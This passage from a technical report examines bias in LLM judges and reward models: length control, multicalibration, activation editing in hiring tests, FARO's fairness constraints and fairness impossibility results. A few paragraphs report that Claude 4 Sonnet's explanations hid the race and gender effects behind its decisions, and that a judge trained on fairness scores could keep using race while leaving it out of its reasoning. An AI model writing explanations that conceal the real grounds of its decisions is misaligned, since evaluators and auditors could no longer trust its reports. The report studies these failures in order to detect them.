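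Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost distinctions by splitting the task. One call to the model rewrites each answer as a record of its conclusion, the completeness of its support and any unsupported claims, and leaves out the citation display. A second call compares the records. The five judges tested this way picked the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases, at five to six times the price of a single call. Part of this success comes from the rewriting step, which does some of the judging by noting missing support.

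### Adjusting for length

Instead of changing the prompt, an evaluator can adjust the verdicts statistically. Length control, which Dubois and colleagues introduced for AlpacaEval in 2024, estimates how strongly the judge's preference depends on the difference in length and then predicts the verdict for answers of equal length. A simple version uses logistic regression:

log[P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = a + b × (length of A − length of B)

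The coefficient b measures the effect of length, and a is A's advantage when the lengths are equal. The evaluator applies the correction by setting the length difference to zero.

Suppose model A's answers are 100 words longer than model B's, and the judge prefers A 65% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.62. If, in the regression, each extra 100 words adds 0.40 to the log-odds, A's log-odds at equal length are 0.22. That is a win rate of 55%, so length control removes 10 of A's 15 percentage points above an even split.

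Whether A deserved those points depends on why its answers were longer. If the extra 100 words were padding, 55% is the fairer figure. If they answered a part of the question that B had missed, the correction has removed credit that A earned. The regression can't distinguish these cases, because b includes the effect of everything correlated with length.

Besides the padded answers, Soumik's pairs included complete answers matched with versions cut to about 40% of the length. Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash favoured padding, while GPT-4o and Claude did not. Each of the five judges preferred the complete answer to the truncated one in at least 88% of cases. Length control would therefore be more justified for Llama than for Claude, but a full correction could go too far even for Llama.

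An evaluator who has human labels can fit the same regression to the humans' choices and remove only the difference between the judge's length coefficient and the humans'. If the coefficient is 0.30 for humans and 0.40 for the judge, A's win rate drops from 65% to 63%. This correction assumes that the humans gave length the right amount of credit, which was doubtful for the American school essays.

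### Multicalibration

Multicalibration corrects the judge's confidence for many overlapping groups at once, whereas length control corrects one bias at a time. Let f be the judge's confidence that a human would prefer the first answer, and let Y be 1 if the human did and 0 otherwise. Each group has an indicator function g, which equals 1 for comparisons in the group and 0 for the rest. For example, one group could contain the comparisons in which the first answer is longer, and another could contain those in which only the first answer comes from a model in the judge's own family. A comparison can belong to both groups.

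The judge is multicalibrated if, for every group g and every band of confidence I,

| E[(Y − f) × g × 1(f in I)] | ≤ α × τ

Here E is the average over all comparisons, 1(f in I) equals 1 when the confidence falls in the band, α is the permitted error, and τ adjusts for the chance variation expected in the group. In words, the judge's confidence must be about right on average in every group, at every level of confidence.

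The classic procedure is a loop:

1. Compare the judge's confidence with human labels in every group and band.
2. Find a combination where the average error is too large.
3. Shift the confidence for those comparisons by that error.
4. Check all the groups again, because the shift also affects groups that overlap with this one.
5. Stop when no error exceeds the limit.

Suppose the judge reports 0.80 confidence in the first answer for a set of comparisons where that answer is longer, but humans prefer it only 65% of the time. The loop lowers the confidence to 0.65. If the set makes up a tenth of all comparisons, the mean squared error falls by 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.00225. Every correction reduces this error, which cannot fall below zero, so the loop must end.

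CaLLM, the method in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, can correct a judge's errors on groups that nobody has listed. It turns each of the two answers being compared into a long list of numbers called an embedding, then takes the difference between the embeddings and compresses it to between 4 and 32 numbers. An existing program called MCGrad uses these numbers and the judge's confidence to find patterns in the judge's errors and correct them.

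This can fail if the embedding leaves out the relevant information. The researchers prove that the remaining bias in a group is at most the largest value, over the confidence bands, of

{ατ + P(I) × [λφ + ψχ]} / P(g and I)

where P(I) is the share of comparisons in the band and P(g and I) is the share that are also in the group. The other terms are:

- λ, the part of the judge's error that the embedding does not capture
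- φ, the part of group membership that the embedding does not capture
- ψ, the error in the best available approximation of the group
- χ, the systematic error still visible in the embedding, plus an allowance for imperfect calibration

Because these terms multiply in pairs, the embedding doesn't have to identify the group if it captures the judge's errors well. If it captures neither the group nor the errors, the bias can be large. Suppose a judge always reports 0.50, and humans prefer the first answer in 70% of comparisons inside a group and 30% outside it. If the group contains half the comparisons, the judge is calibrated overall but off by 0.20 inside the group. The procedure can't detect this error if the embedding is the same for every comparison.

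If the evaluator adds the group g to the input, φ and ψ become zero and the bound shrinks to ατ / P(g and I). The guarantee is still weak for rare groups, because a small P(g and I) makes the bound large.

The researchers tested CaLLM on five collections of human-labelled comparisons, with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge.

| Collection | Comparisons | Content |
|---|---|---|
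| PKU | 73,900 | Answers to safety-related prompts |
| Arena | 53,800 | Users' votes on chatbot answers |
| PPE | 10,200 | Votes on prompts in several languages |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | Chat, safety and reasoning, with checked labels |
| MT-Bench | 709 | Expert preferences |

Without information about the groups, CaLLM reduced the median calibration error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family. The best reductions among four other methods were about 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy was about 4.6 percentage points higher on average than the raw judge's. Specifying the groups reduced length error by another 32% on average and also reduced position error in all five collections. The results were similar with Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge. The method also works with embeddings from a separate small model, so it doesn't require access to the judge's internals.

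The gain in accuracy comes from better calibration. If the correction lowers the judge's confidence that the first answer is better from 0.55 to 0.40, the verdict switches to the second answer. If 0.40 is the true probability, the switch raises the chance of a correct verdict from 40% to 60%.

CaLLM had an advantage over some of the other methods, however, because it learned from four-fifths of the human labels in each collection, about 59,000 for PKU, while judging in both orders needs none. With that many labels, the procedure may be learning what people like as well as correcting the judge. A model that predicts human preferences from the embeddings alone would show how much of the gain comes from this. Results were worse with fewer labels. The remaining position error was 2.8% for PKU but 13.4% for MT-Bench, where noise in the small test sets also contributes. The tests also put length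 control at a disadvantage, because they measured agreement with human preferences, which may themselves depend on length.

These tests covered features of answers, not demographic groups. In principle, an evaluator could define g by a writer's first language or race and run the same procedure. That would require reliable labels for enough people in each group, and the corrected judge would reproduce any prejudice in those labels.

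### Hiring prompts and internal activations

Fairness instructions are the simplest way to stop a judge from treating groups differently, and earlier studies found that they worked in hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks tested whether they still work when the prompt is more realistic. They took 111 real CVs from information technology, changed the names to suggest that the candidate was a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

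With a short, generic prompt, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points in all four open-weight models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

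Step-by-step reasoning closed the gap for the three commercial models, but it returned when the prompt also required them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name, yet none of its explanations mentioned race or gender, so an employer who reads a judge's explanations would miss the bias.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. The method has four steps:

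1. Run the model on artificial examples that state or imply race and gender, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, rescale the result, and treat it as a direction u that represents the attribute.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model reads a CV, move every activation v to that midpoint:

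v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The dot product v·u is the activation's position along the direction. If the average position is 3 for white candidates and 1 for Black candidates, the midpoint is 2. Activations at 2.8 and 1.1 both move to 2, and their other components stay the same. This direction then carries no information about race, although other traces of race may remain.

On the four open-weight models, editing reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every scenario, and usually to below 1. It also reduced the bias from university names, although the researchers had derived the directions from other examples. This supports their view that the models were inferring race from the university. In tests that had shown no bias, interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

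Moving activations to the midpoint lowered accuracy on MMLU by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. Deleting the direction altogether severely damaged the Gemma 3 models.

Editing requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model cannot use it. The experiment also covered only one occupation, two races and two genders, and the prompts usually lacked a detailed job description.

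Nobody appears to have replicated the editing result directly, and related work has had mixed results. Nguyen and Tan (2025), cited by Karvonen and Marks, tried to erase race from two smaller models, but their method removed only about half the bias and transferred poorly to other prompts. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 of Karvonen and Marks's CVs, in which strengthening or weakening a direction for expertise changed hiring rates. It found no significant differences between demographic groups, but a sample that small could easily fail to reveal a gap of several points.

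The direction of the bias may not be stable either. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 paired applications each and found that racial bias reversed between model generations. This is a reason to prefer corrections that treat both groups symmetrically, as the midpoint does, over an instruction or a fixed bonus designed to help one group. Results for fairness instructions are also inconsistent outside this experiment. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reports that they reduced disability bias in one study but only hid bias at the surface in another. An employer therefore has to test a fairness instruction with the full prompt it will use, and again whenever the prompt or the model changes.

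## Training the evaluator under fairness constraints

Developers can train a judge to give fewer biased verdicts instead of correcting its verdicts afterward. This matters most for reward models, because other models learn from their scores.

### How optimisation magnifies a small bias

Suppose a chatbot writes half its answers in a formal style and half in a casual one, and the two kinds are equally good, but a reward model scores the formal answers 0.2 points higher. On the usual scale for reward models, that gap corresponds to a predicted 55% chance that people prefer the formal answer. A bias of this size would hardly affect a comparison between two chatbots.

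Now suppose a developer trains the chatbot against this reward model. The usual method rewards high scores and penalises the chatbot for drifting away from its original behaviour. If the training works perfectly, the result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a formal answer by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, the share of formal answers rises from 50% to 88%, and with β at 0.05 it rises to 98%. The casual style almost disappears, although people like it just as much.

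Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, found similar effects in image generation. They studied six scorers that rate how well an image fits a prompt or how much people would like it. An image generator turns random noise into a picture, and the team repeatedly adjusted the noise to raise the picture's score. The team left the generator unchanged, so the experiment shows what optimisation does to single images. Training a generator against the same scorer would shift its pictures in the same direction, but the team did not measure by how much.

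The prompts in one test, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", mentioned neither race nor gender. The researchers first found noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender, then raised the image's score. With the HPS scorer, 89.2% of the images that had not shown a white person showed one afterwards. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP, a general model that matches images with text. Images that began with a white person nearly always kept one. Raising the ImageReward score also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

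When the researchers lowered the score instead, most of the images continued to show people who were not white. This suggests that the scorer caused the effect, rather than any tendency of the image generator to produce white doctors by default when the noise is disturbed. The exact percentages are less certain, because the team classified race by comparing each image with photographs of real people using CLIP's internal representation, and HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP. Optimising against HPS could therefore change the classification more than it changes what a person would see.

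Another test used prompts that did name a race and gender. Raising the score from PickScore, a model trained on users' choices between images, increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual. The increase was 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men.

The researchers also scored matched images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of white people highest even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". The score gaps varied in size but were consistent in direction, and an optimiser will follow a consistent direction even if each step gains little. An auditor who dismisses a small score gap in a reward model may therefore miss a bias that becomes large in training.

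Reward models for text also react to identity. When Zhou and colleagues put a statement of racial identity before the better answer, the seven reward models they tested reversed between 18% and 55% of their correct verdicts. As with the other judges, some of these reversals may be a reaction to the remark's irrelevance rather than to race.

### Adding a penalty for unfairness

Most methods for training a fairer scorer add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

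total loss = prediction loss + λ × disparity

The prediction loss measures how badly the scorer reproduces the human labels. The disparity is a gap between groups, such as the difference in their pass rates or in the scorer's sensitivity. The weight λ determines how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap.

Suppose a judge of job applications gives a weight w, from 0 to 1, to whether the applicant has unpaid work experience. Such experience helps predict success in the job, but counting it favours one group. The judge's error rate is 0.10 + 0.10(1 − w)², and the gap between the groups is 0.20w. Minimising the error rate plus λ times the gap gives w = 1 − λ.

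| λ | Weight on unpaid experience | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90.0% | 20 points |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 89.4% | 15 points |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 87.5% | 10 points |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 84.4% | 5 points |
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 0 points |

Halving the gap lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, and closing the rest lowers it by another 7.5. The early reductions lower accuracy less because the judge is near its most accurate setting, where a small change in the weight makes little difference to its errors.

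With a fixed penalty, the developer chooses λ but not the resulting gap, which can vary with the data even when λ stays the same. For example, if ignoring unpaid experience reduced accuracy by twice as much, a λ of 0.50 would leave a gap of 15 points instead of 10.

With a constraint, the developer chooses the largest acceptable gap and the training procedure finds λ. After each round of training, it updates the weight:

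λ ← λ + η × (gap − permitted gap)

with a minimum of zero, where η is the step size. If the permitted gap is 5 points and η is 2, λ goes from 0 to 0.30, then 0.48, then 0.59, and approaches 0.75. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14, 10.4 and 8.2 on its way to 5. Now it is the loss of accuracy that the developer can't choose, and if no scorer can meet the constraint, λ keeps growing.

### FARO

In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) trained reward models under constraints of this kind. Their method, FARO, starts from pairs of answers, each marked with the answer a person preferred and with that person's group, such as gender or race. They took the pairs from PRISM, which links conversations to participants' profiles.

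The prediction loss is the standard one for reward models. If r is the score of an answer,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))

preference loss = −average of log p

Here p is the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's choice. If the model scores the preferred answer 2 and the rejected one 1, p is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the scores are reversed, p is 0.27 and the pair adds 1.31.

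FARO then averages p over all the pairs from each group i, which gives qᵢ, and requires these averages to be close:

|q₁ − qᵢ| ≤ γᵢ

where γᵢ is the permitted gap for group i. If the average is 0.70 for men and 0.62 for women, and the permitted gap is 0.05, the reward model breaks the constraint by 0.03.

FARO uses the average of p as a differentiable substitute for how often the reward model ranks each group's pairs correctly, which would be the more natural quantity to compare. Training makes small changes to the model's weights, following whichever direction reduces the loss. A small change usually leaves every ranking as it was, but it does change the average of p a little.

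The gap in this substitute can be smaller than the gap in correct rankings, although Choi and colleagues say it is always at least as large. If p is 0.51 for every pair from one group and 0.49 for every pair from another, the averages differ by only 0.02, but the reward model ranks all of the first group's pairs correctly and all of the second group's wrongly. Anyone who uses the method should therefore also check the ranking accuracy for each group.

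The symbol q₁ in the constraint belongs to an anchor group, with which FARO compares all the others. Three genders and three kinds of employment make nine combined groups, which would need 36 pairwise comparisons without an anchor but only 8 with one. If every group is within 3 points of the anchor, any two groups are within 6 points of each other. However, the number of combined groups still multiplies with each trait a developer adds.

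The training alternates between the reward model and the penalties:

1. Set every λ to zero.
2. Train the reward model on the preference loss plus the penalties until the total hardly improves.
3. Measure the gaps. Raise λ for each constraint that the model breaks and lower it for each one that it meets with room to spare, keeping every λ between zero and a maximum R.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds.
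5. Average the weights of the reward models from all the rounds.

The same penalties can be added to methods that train a chatbot on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

### What FARO's three criteria require

FARO offers three constraints, which have familiar names but unfamiliar meanings.

In FARO, demographic parity means that the reward model agrees equally well with the preferences of each group, whereas it usually means that groups receive favourable evaluations at the same rate. FARO's version is useful when the groups are raters, because it prevents a reward model from learning the tastes of the majority and ignoring everyone else's. But it doesn't stop the reward model from treating the people described in a text unfairly. If men and women both prefer answers that assume a nurse is a woman, a reward model can satisfy parity by rewarding that stereotype.

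A reward model can also equalize its agreement with different groups by getting worse at predicting the choices of the group it served better. Strict parity forces this when the members of one group disagree more with one another, so that no model could predict their choices well.

FARO uses "counterfactual fairness" to mean parity within each level of a trait that the reward model may take into account. A chatbot for schools, for example, may reasonably give different answers to pupils of different ages, but not to boys and girls of the same age. FARO would then compare the reward model's agreement with boys and its agreement with girls at each age. Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues defined it, concerns what would have happened if a boy had been a girl, and it requires a causal model. FARO's comparison involves neither, so "conditional parity" is a better name for it.

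The equalised odds constraint has a more serious problem. Equalised odds normally compares groups among items with the same true label, but the paper defines the label Y as 1 if the reward model ranks the pair correctly and 0 if it does not. Taken literally, the constraint compares the groups' average p separately among correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs, and ignores how many pairs of each kind there are.

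| | Pairs ranked correctly | Average p when right | Average p when wrong | Average p overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Group B | 60% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

This reward model satisfies the constraint exactly, although it makes four times as many mistakes about group B. Using the human label instead would not help, because FARO always lists the preferred answer first, so every pair has the same label and the constraint reduces to parity.

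### What FARO guarantees

Choi and colleagues give a bound on how far the final reward model can exceed the permitted gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the excess is at most

ρ + R/√T + √(log(1/δ) / n_min)

ρ is the error from stopping each round of training early, and the second term shrinks as the number of rounds grows. A developer can reduce both by using more compute. The third term depends on n_min, the number of pairs from the smallest group. If n_min drops from 10,000 to 100, the term becomes ten times larger, and extra data from the other groups cannot make up for it. The effective number of pairs may be even smaller when a few people each supply many of them.

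The bound is more useful for identifying what matters than for certifying a particular model. Its proof assumes convexity, which ensures that the gap of an averaged solution is no larger than the average gap of the individual solutions. Neural networks are not convex, so averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one.

A second theorem concerns the chatbot that a developer trains against the reward model:

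gap with FARO's reward model ≤ gap with an ordinary reward model + ε

where ε is the slack left over from the training of the reward model. The theorem promises a chatbot about as fair as the one the developer would have had anyway, or fairer. It doesn't promise a fair one. If training against an ordinary reward model leads to a gap of 30 points, a gap of 30 points with FARO is consistent with the theorem.

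Even this modest guarantee depends on a weak step in the proof. An answer with a higher score becomes more probable after training, and the proof uses this to conclude that a smaller gap in the reward model must lead to a smaller gap in the chatbot. But the premise is about individual answers, and the conclusion does not follow for averages over groups.

The paper also gives an upper bound on how much training can widen a chatbot's fairness gap. The gap grows by at most √(2D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its original behaviour. The bound is informative only for very light training, since it allows an increase of 20 points when D is 0.02 and 100 points when D is 0.5.

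### FARO's results

The team tested FARO on three small models with 1.5 billion to about 4 billion parameters. The main test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. The ambiguous questions don't give enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer is "unknown". The table shows the bias score on these questions, where zero means the model's wrong answers follow stereotypes no more often than they go against them.

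| Model | Original | Parity | Equalised odds | Conditional parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy never fell by more than two points. Equalised odds helped least for every model, which might be expected because this constraint does not account for how often the reward model is wrong.

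The large drop for Gemma is the least reliable of these results because the researchers took its original score from published figures but measured the other two models' scores themselves. Part of the drop may therefore come from a difference in procedure. The best reductions for Phi and Qwen were 24% and 30%. Gemma did not get better at recognising that a question had no answer. Its accuracy on ambiguous questions was 63.9% originally and 63.2% with the parity constraint, so it still picked one of the two people more than a third of the time, but its picks were less stereotyped.

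The comparison also uses the original language model as its baseline. A reward model trained on PRISM without any constraint would have been a better baseline, because training on PRISM may itself reduce stereotyping. This is quite possible, since the parity constraint does not involve stereotypes.

In another test, the reward models chose the best of ten outputs for prompts that mention demographic groups. With Gemma, the chosen outputs were 0.46 times as toxic as ordinary ones under parity and 0.19 times as toxic under equalised odds, compared with 0.71 for the baseline. Equalised odds therefore did better than parity here, the reverse of the result on BBQ. For the other two models, the ratio stayed above 0.9 under every constraint. This test measured average toxicity, which can fall while the difference between groups stays the same.

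In both tests, the reward model picked from existing answers, so the results in the table don't show how biased a chatbot would be after full training with that reward model.

An experiment with American census data, which included an unconstrained baseline, trained classifiers to predict whether a person had a job. The parity constraint reduced the gap in predicted rates from 3.7 points to 0.7, while a method that adjusts an ordinary classifier after training reduced it only to 2.6. Accuracy did not fall. But the parity constraint left the equalised odds gap at about 11 points. A constraint on equalised odds reduced that gap to 7.3 points, a small change compared with the variation in the results. A constraint on one criterion may therefore not improve another.

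### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group optimisation avoids the problem of closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. It measures the prediction loss separately for each group and minimises the largest one:

minimise the maximum over groups g of L_g

Suppose group A makes up 80% of the raters and group B 20%, and a developer has to choose between three reward models.

| Reward model | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | Average | Gap | Lowest |
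|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 60% | 76.0% | 20 points | 60% |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 60.0% | 0 points | 60% |
| Z | 74% | 66% | 72.4% | 8 points | 66% |

Ordinary training would select X, which has the best average. A strict parity constraint would select Y, which is worse than X for group A and no better for group B. Worst-group optimisation would select Z.

The training procedure gives each group a weight. After each round, it multiplies that weight by e^(ηL_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η is the step size, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.4 and 0.7, and η is 1, the new weights are 0.43 and 0.57. The group with the larger loss therefore counts more in the next round.

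This method can waste effort on a group whose labels are noisy. If the members of group B disagree with one another so much that no reward model could match more than 60% of their choices, B will always have the largest loss. The method will then keep raising B's weight and sacrifice accuracy on group A for little or no gain. A developer can reduce this problem by first training a separate reward model for each group, then training the shared model to minimise the largest gap between its loss on a group and the loss of that group's own model.

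A reward model can memorise the few dozen pairs from a small group, so a low training loss for that group is weak evidence that the model will perform well on new pairs from the same people. The developer should use the loss on held-out pairs to decide when to stop training, but a small group may have too few pairs to spare.

### Training against surface biases

When the bias follows a feature of the text, such as its length, developers can train the judge on many examples in which that feature is misleading, and a constraint on groups is unnecessary.

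Zhou and colleagues built such training data for the 12 biases in JudgeBiasBench. For most of these biases, GPT-4o wrote an additional bad answer to each question that contained subtle errors and the suspect feature. GPT-4o then checked that the original good answer was still better, and this check removed 11.9% of the examples.

Judges that write out a verdict first learned from examples of GPT-4o's reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Reward models learned to score the good answer s⁺ above the ordinary bad answer s⁻ and the biased bad answers s̃ all at once:

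loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ) + Σ e^(s̃/τ)) ]

The constant τ sets how much small differences in score matter. The loss is low only if the good answer scores higher than every other answer.

| Judge | Flip rate, ordinary training | Flip rate, bias-aware training | Accuracy before injection | Accuracy after injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, written verdicts | 20.7% | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
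| Qwen 2.5 7B, reward model | 33.3% | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | 31.2% | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

The last two columns show the judges with bias-aware training. The new examples account for most of the improvement. The Qwen reward model still had a flip rate of 30.4% when trained with the same formula but without the biased answers.

However, the retrained judges also seem to have learned the opposite bias. Adding a misleading feature to the worse answer should make a pair harder to judge, or at least no easier, and all 18 judges in the original benchmark lost accuracy when this was done. The retrained judges gained 5 to 6.5 points, as if they now treated length or confidence as a sign of a bad answer. The filtering of the test items could explain some of the gain, because the injected pairs had to be clear enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the judges could also have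 learned the opposite bias from the training data, where, as in the benchmark, the suspect feature always belongs to a bad answer.

The race and gender examples carry a similar risk because they place the identity cue in the bad answer, so a judge could learn to mark down anyone who mentions being Black or a woman. For each retrained judge, the team reports only an average flip rate over all the biases that apply to it, which could hide such a penalty.

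On JudgeBench, the retrained judges' agreement with the correct answers was also 2.6 to 4.0 points lower than after ordinary training, although the two reward models improved slightly on some other tests. When the training mix went from one biased pair for every four ordinary ones to equal numbers of each, the written-verdict judge's flip rate rose from 10.8% to 11.9%, and its agreement with another set of human preferences fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

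Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained judges in three stages. The judge first learned to follow an explicit rubric. It then saw pairs of judgments on the same answers, one sound and one swayed by order, length or formatting, and learned to produce the sound one. The last stage rewarded consistency between scores and direct comparisons, so a judge that scored one answer 8 and another 6 should also pick the first when comparing them.

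The version with 8 billion parameters agreed with human labels on 76.8% of comparisons in one test, compared with 69.6% for the model it started from. Its scores and comparisons were consistent 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6%. Removing the debiasing stage lowered agreement by about one percentage point, to 75.7%.

Despite its name, FairJudge was not tested for fairness between groups of people, and its published results do not directly measure position or length bias. A stronger model produced the sound judgments in the second stage, so the judge may inherit any bias in that model.

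### Rewarding fair reasoning

Some judges write out their reasoning before they decide, which gives developers something else to score. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained a small model to rate each step of another model's reasoning as fair or biased. The method has five steps:

1. Four Llama models answer 4,395 BBQ questions many times, which produces 255,000 reasoning steps.
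2. GPT-4o-mini labels each step as biased or unbiased.
3. A model with a billion parameters, the Fairness Reward Model, learns to predict these labels.
4. For a new decision, the judge produces 32 separate chains of reasoning, and the Fairness Reward Model gives each chain the average score of its steps.
5. The chains vote on the answer, and fairer chains get more weight.

A chain with a fairness score of r gets a weight proportional to e^(r/τ), where a smaller τ makes fairness count more. In one example, two chains assessed whether the same defendant was likely to reoffend. One relied on the defendant's record, predicted a low risk and scored 0.93. The other cited the defendant's race, predicted a high risk and scored 0.70. With τ at 0.2, the first chain counts 3.2 times as much as the second. With τ at 0.01, the second has practically no influence.

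The same Fairness Reward Model reduced gaps in three tasks it had not been trained on. When a small Llama model predicted reoffending, the difference in false positives between African American and white defendants fell by 25% to 75%. When it classified comments as toxic or not, the equalised odds gap between comments mentioning Muslims and those mentioning Christians fell by more than ten points, from above 60. The gender gap in predicting people's occupations from their biographies narrowed by more than 20%. The reward model did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of these tasks, whereas telling the language model to be fair often did.

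Results with a Mistral model were more mixed. On the reoffending task, its overall equalised odds gap shrank, but the gap in sensitivity was wider than under a simple majority vote. Hall and colleagues also set τ to 0.01 for this model instead of 0.2. An evaluator would need labelled cases to choose τ for each judge.

The labels are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on 75% of a sample of steps, while the humans agreed with one another on 88%. GPT-4o-mini labeled 79% of steps unbiased. If the humans used the two labels in the same proportions, chance would produce 67% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.25. The annotators were three of the paper's authors.

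GPT-4o-mini sometimes flagged a step just because it named a group, and it missed bias that was only implied. Averaging over steps causes further mistakes. One chain mentioned a stereotype about African Americans but decided on other grounds, and it scored 0.744. Another used the stereotype in its conclusion and scored 0.745, so it was rated slightly fairer.

A more basic limit is that the Fairness Reward Model scores only the reasoning the judge writes down. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned race or gender, even when the candidate's name had changed the decision, so a model that scores reasoning steps would have detected no bias.

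So far the method only reweights votes and leaves the judge unchanged. Hall and colleagues suggest also using the fairness scores as a reward in reinforcement learning. That would expose the Fairness Reward Model to the same pressure as the image scorers, because the judge would learn to write whatever reasoning scores highest. The judge could raise its score by reasoning more fairly, or by leaving race out of the explanation while still using it in the decision. A developer could tell which had happened by auditing the trained judge with matched pairs and looking only at its decisions.

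## When fairness criteria conflict or the reference labels are biased

Anyone who trains or corrects a judge for fairness has to choose a criterion, because a judge that meets one usually fails another. The essays in the first section showed one such conflict. Two proofs show that these conflicts are almost always unavoidable.

### Equal error rates against equal meaning

Suppose 60% of group A's essays and 30% of group B's are good, and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 in both groups. With 1,000 essays from each group, the results are as follows.

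| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good, passed | 480 | 240 |
| Good, failed | 120 | 60 |
| Bad, passed | 80 | 140 |
| Bad, failed | 320 | 560 |
| Share passed | 56% | 38% |
| Share of passes that are correct | 86% | 63% |

The judge satisfies equalised odds, but a pass means much less in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that explains why. In this report's terms, with θ as the share of good work and v as the share of passes that are correct,

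1 − specificity = [θ/(1 − θ)] × [(1 − v)/v] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same v and the same sensitivity but a different θ, their specificities must differ. For 86% of group B's passes to be correct without failing more good essays, the judge would need a specificity of 0.94 in that group. It would then pass 6% of group B's bad essays, compared with 20% of group A's.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk rating implied the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If a high-risk rating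 is equally likely to be correct for both groups and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each, the difference in reoffending rates alone makes the false alarm rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They ask for calibration within groups, and also that good work should get the same average score in both groups, and bad work likewise. A short calculation shows the problem. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its share of good work, so

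θ = θx + (1 − θ)y

where x is the average score of good work and y that of bad work. If x is 0.7 and y is 0.2, the equation holds only when θ is 40%. A group with 60% or 30% good work would need a different x or y.

The two exceptions are perfect prediction, where x is 1, y is 0 and the equation holds for any θ, and equal base rates, where both groups have the same share of good work. With equal base rates, even a judge that gives everyone the same score meets all three conditions, so meeting them doesn't show that a judge is useful.

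For pass-or-fail verdicts, Chouldechova's equation allows one more exception. A judge that never passes bad work can have the same sensitivity in both groups, and all its passes are correct. But its fails are still wrong more often in one group than in the other. If it passes half of the good essays in the example and no bad ones, 43% of the essays it fails in group A are good, compared with 18% in group B.

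### Approximate fairness and the harm at stake

Accepting approximate rather than exact equality resolves the conflict only when the groups' base rates are nearly equal or the judge is nearly perfect. With base rates of 52% and 48%, 81% of the passes from the judge in the table would be correct for one group and 79% for the other, a difference few people would object to. With the original base rates but a sensitivity and specificity of 0.98, the figures would be 99% and 95%. Otherwise the conflict remains large. Kleinberg's team proved that, in general, a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only in these two cases.

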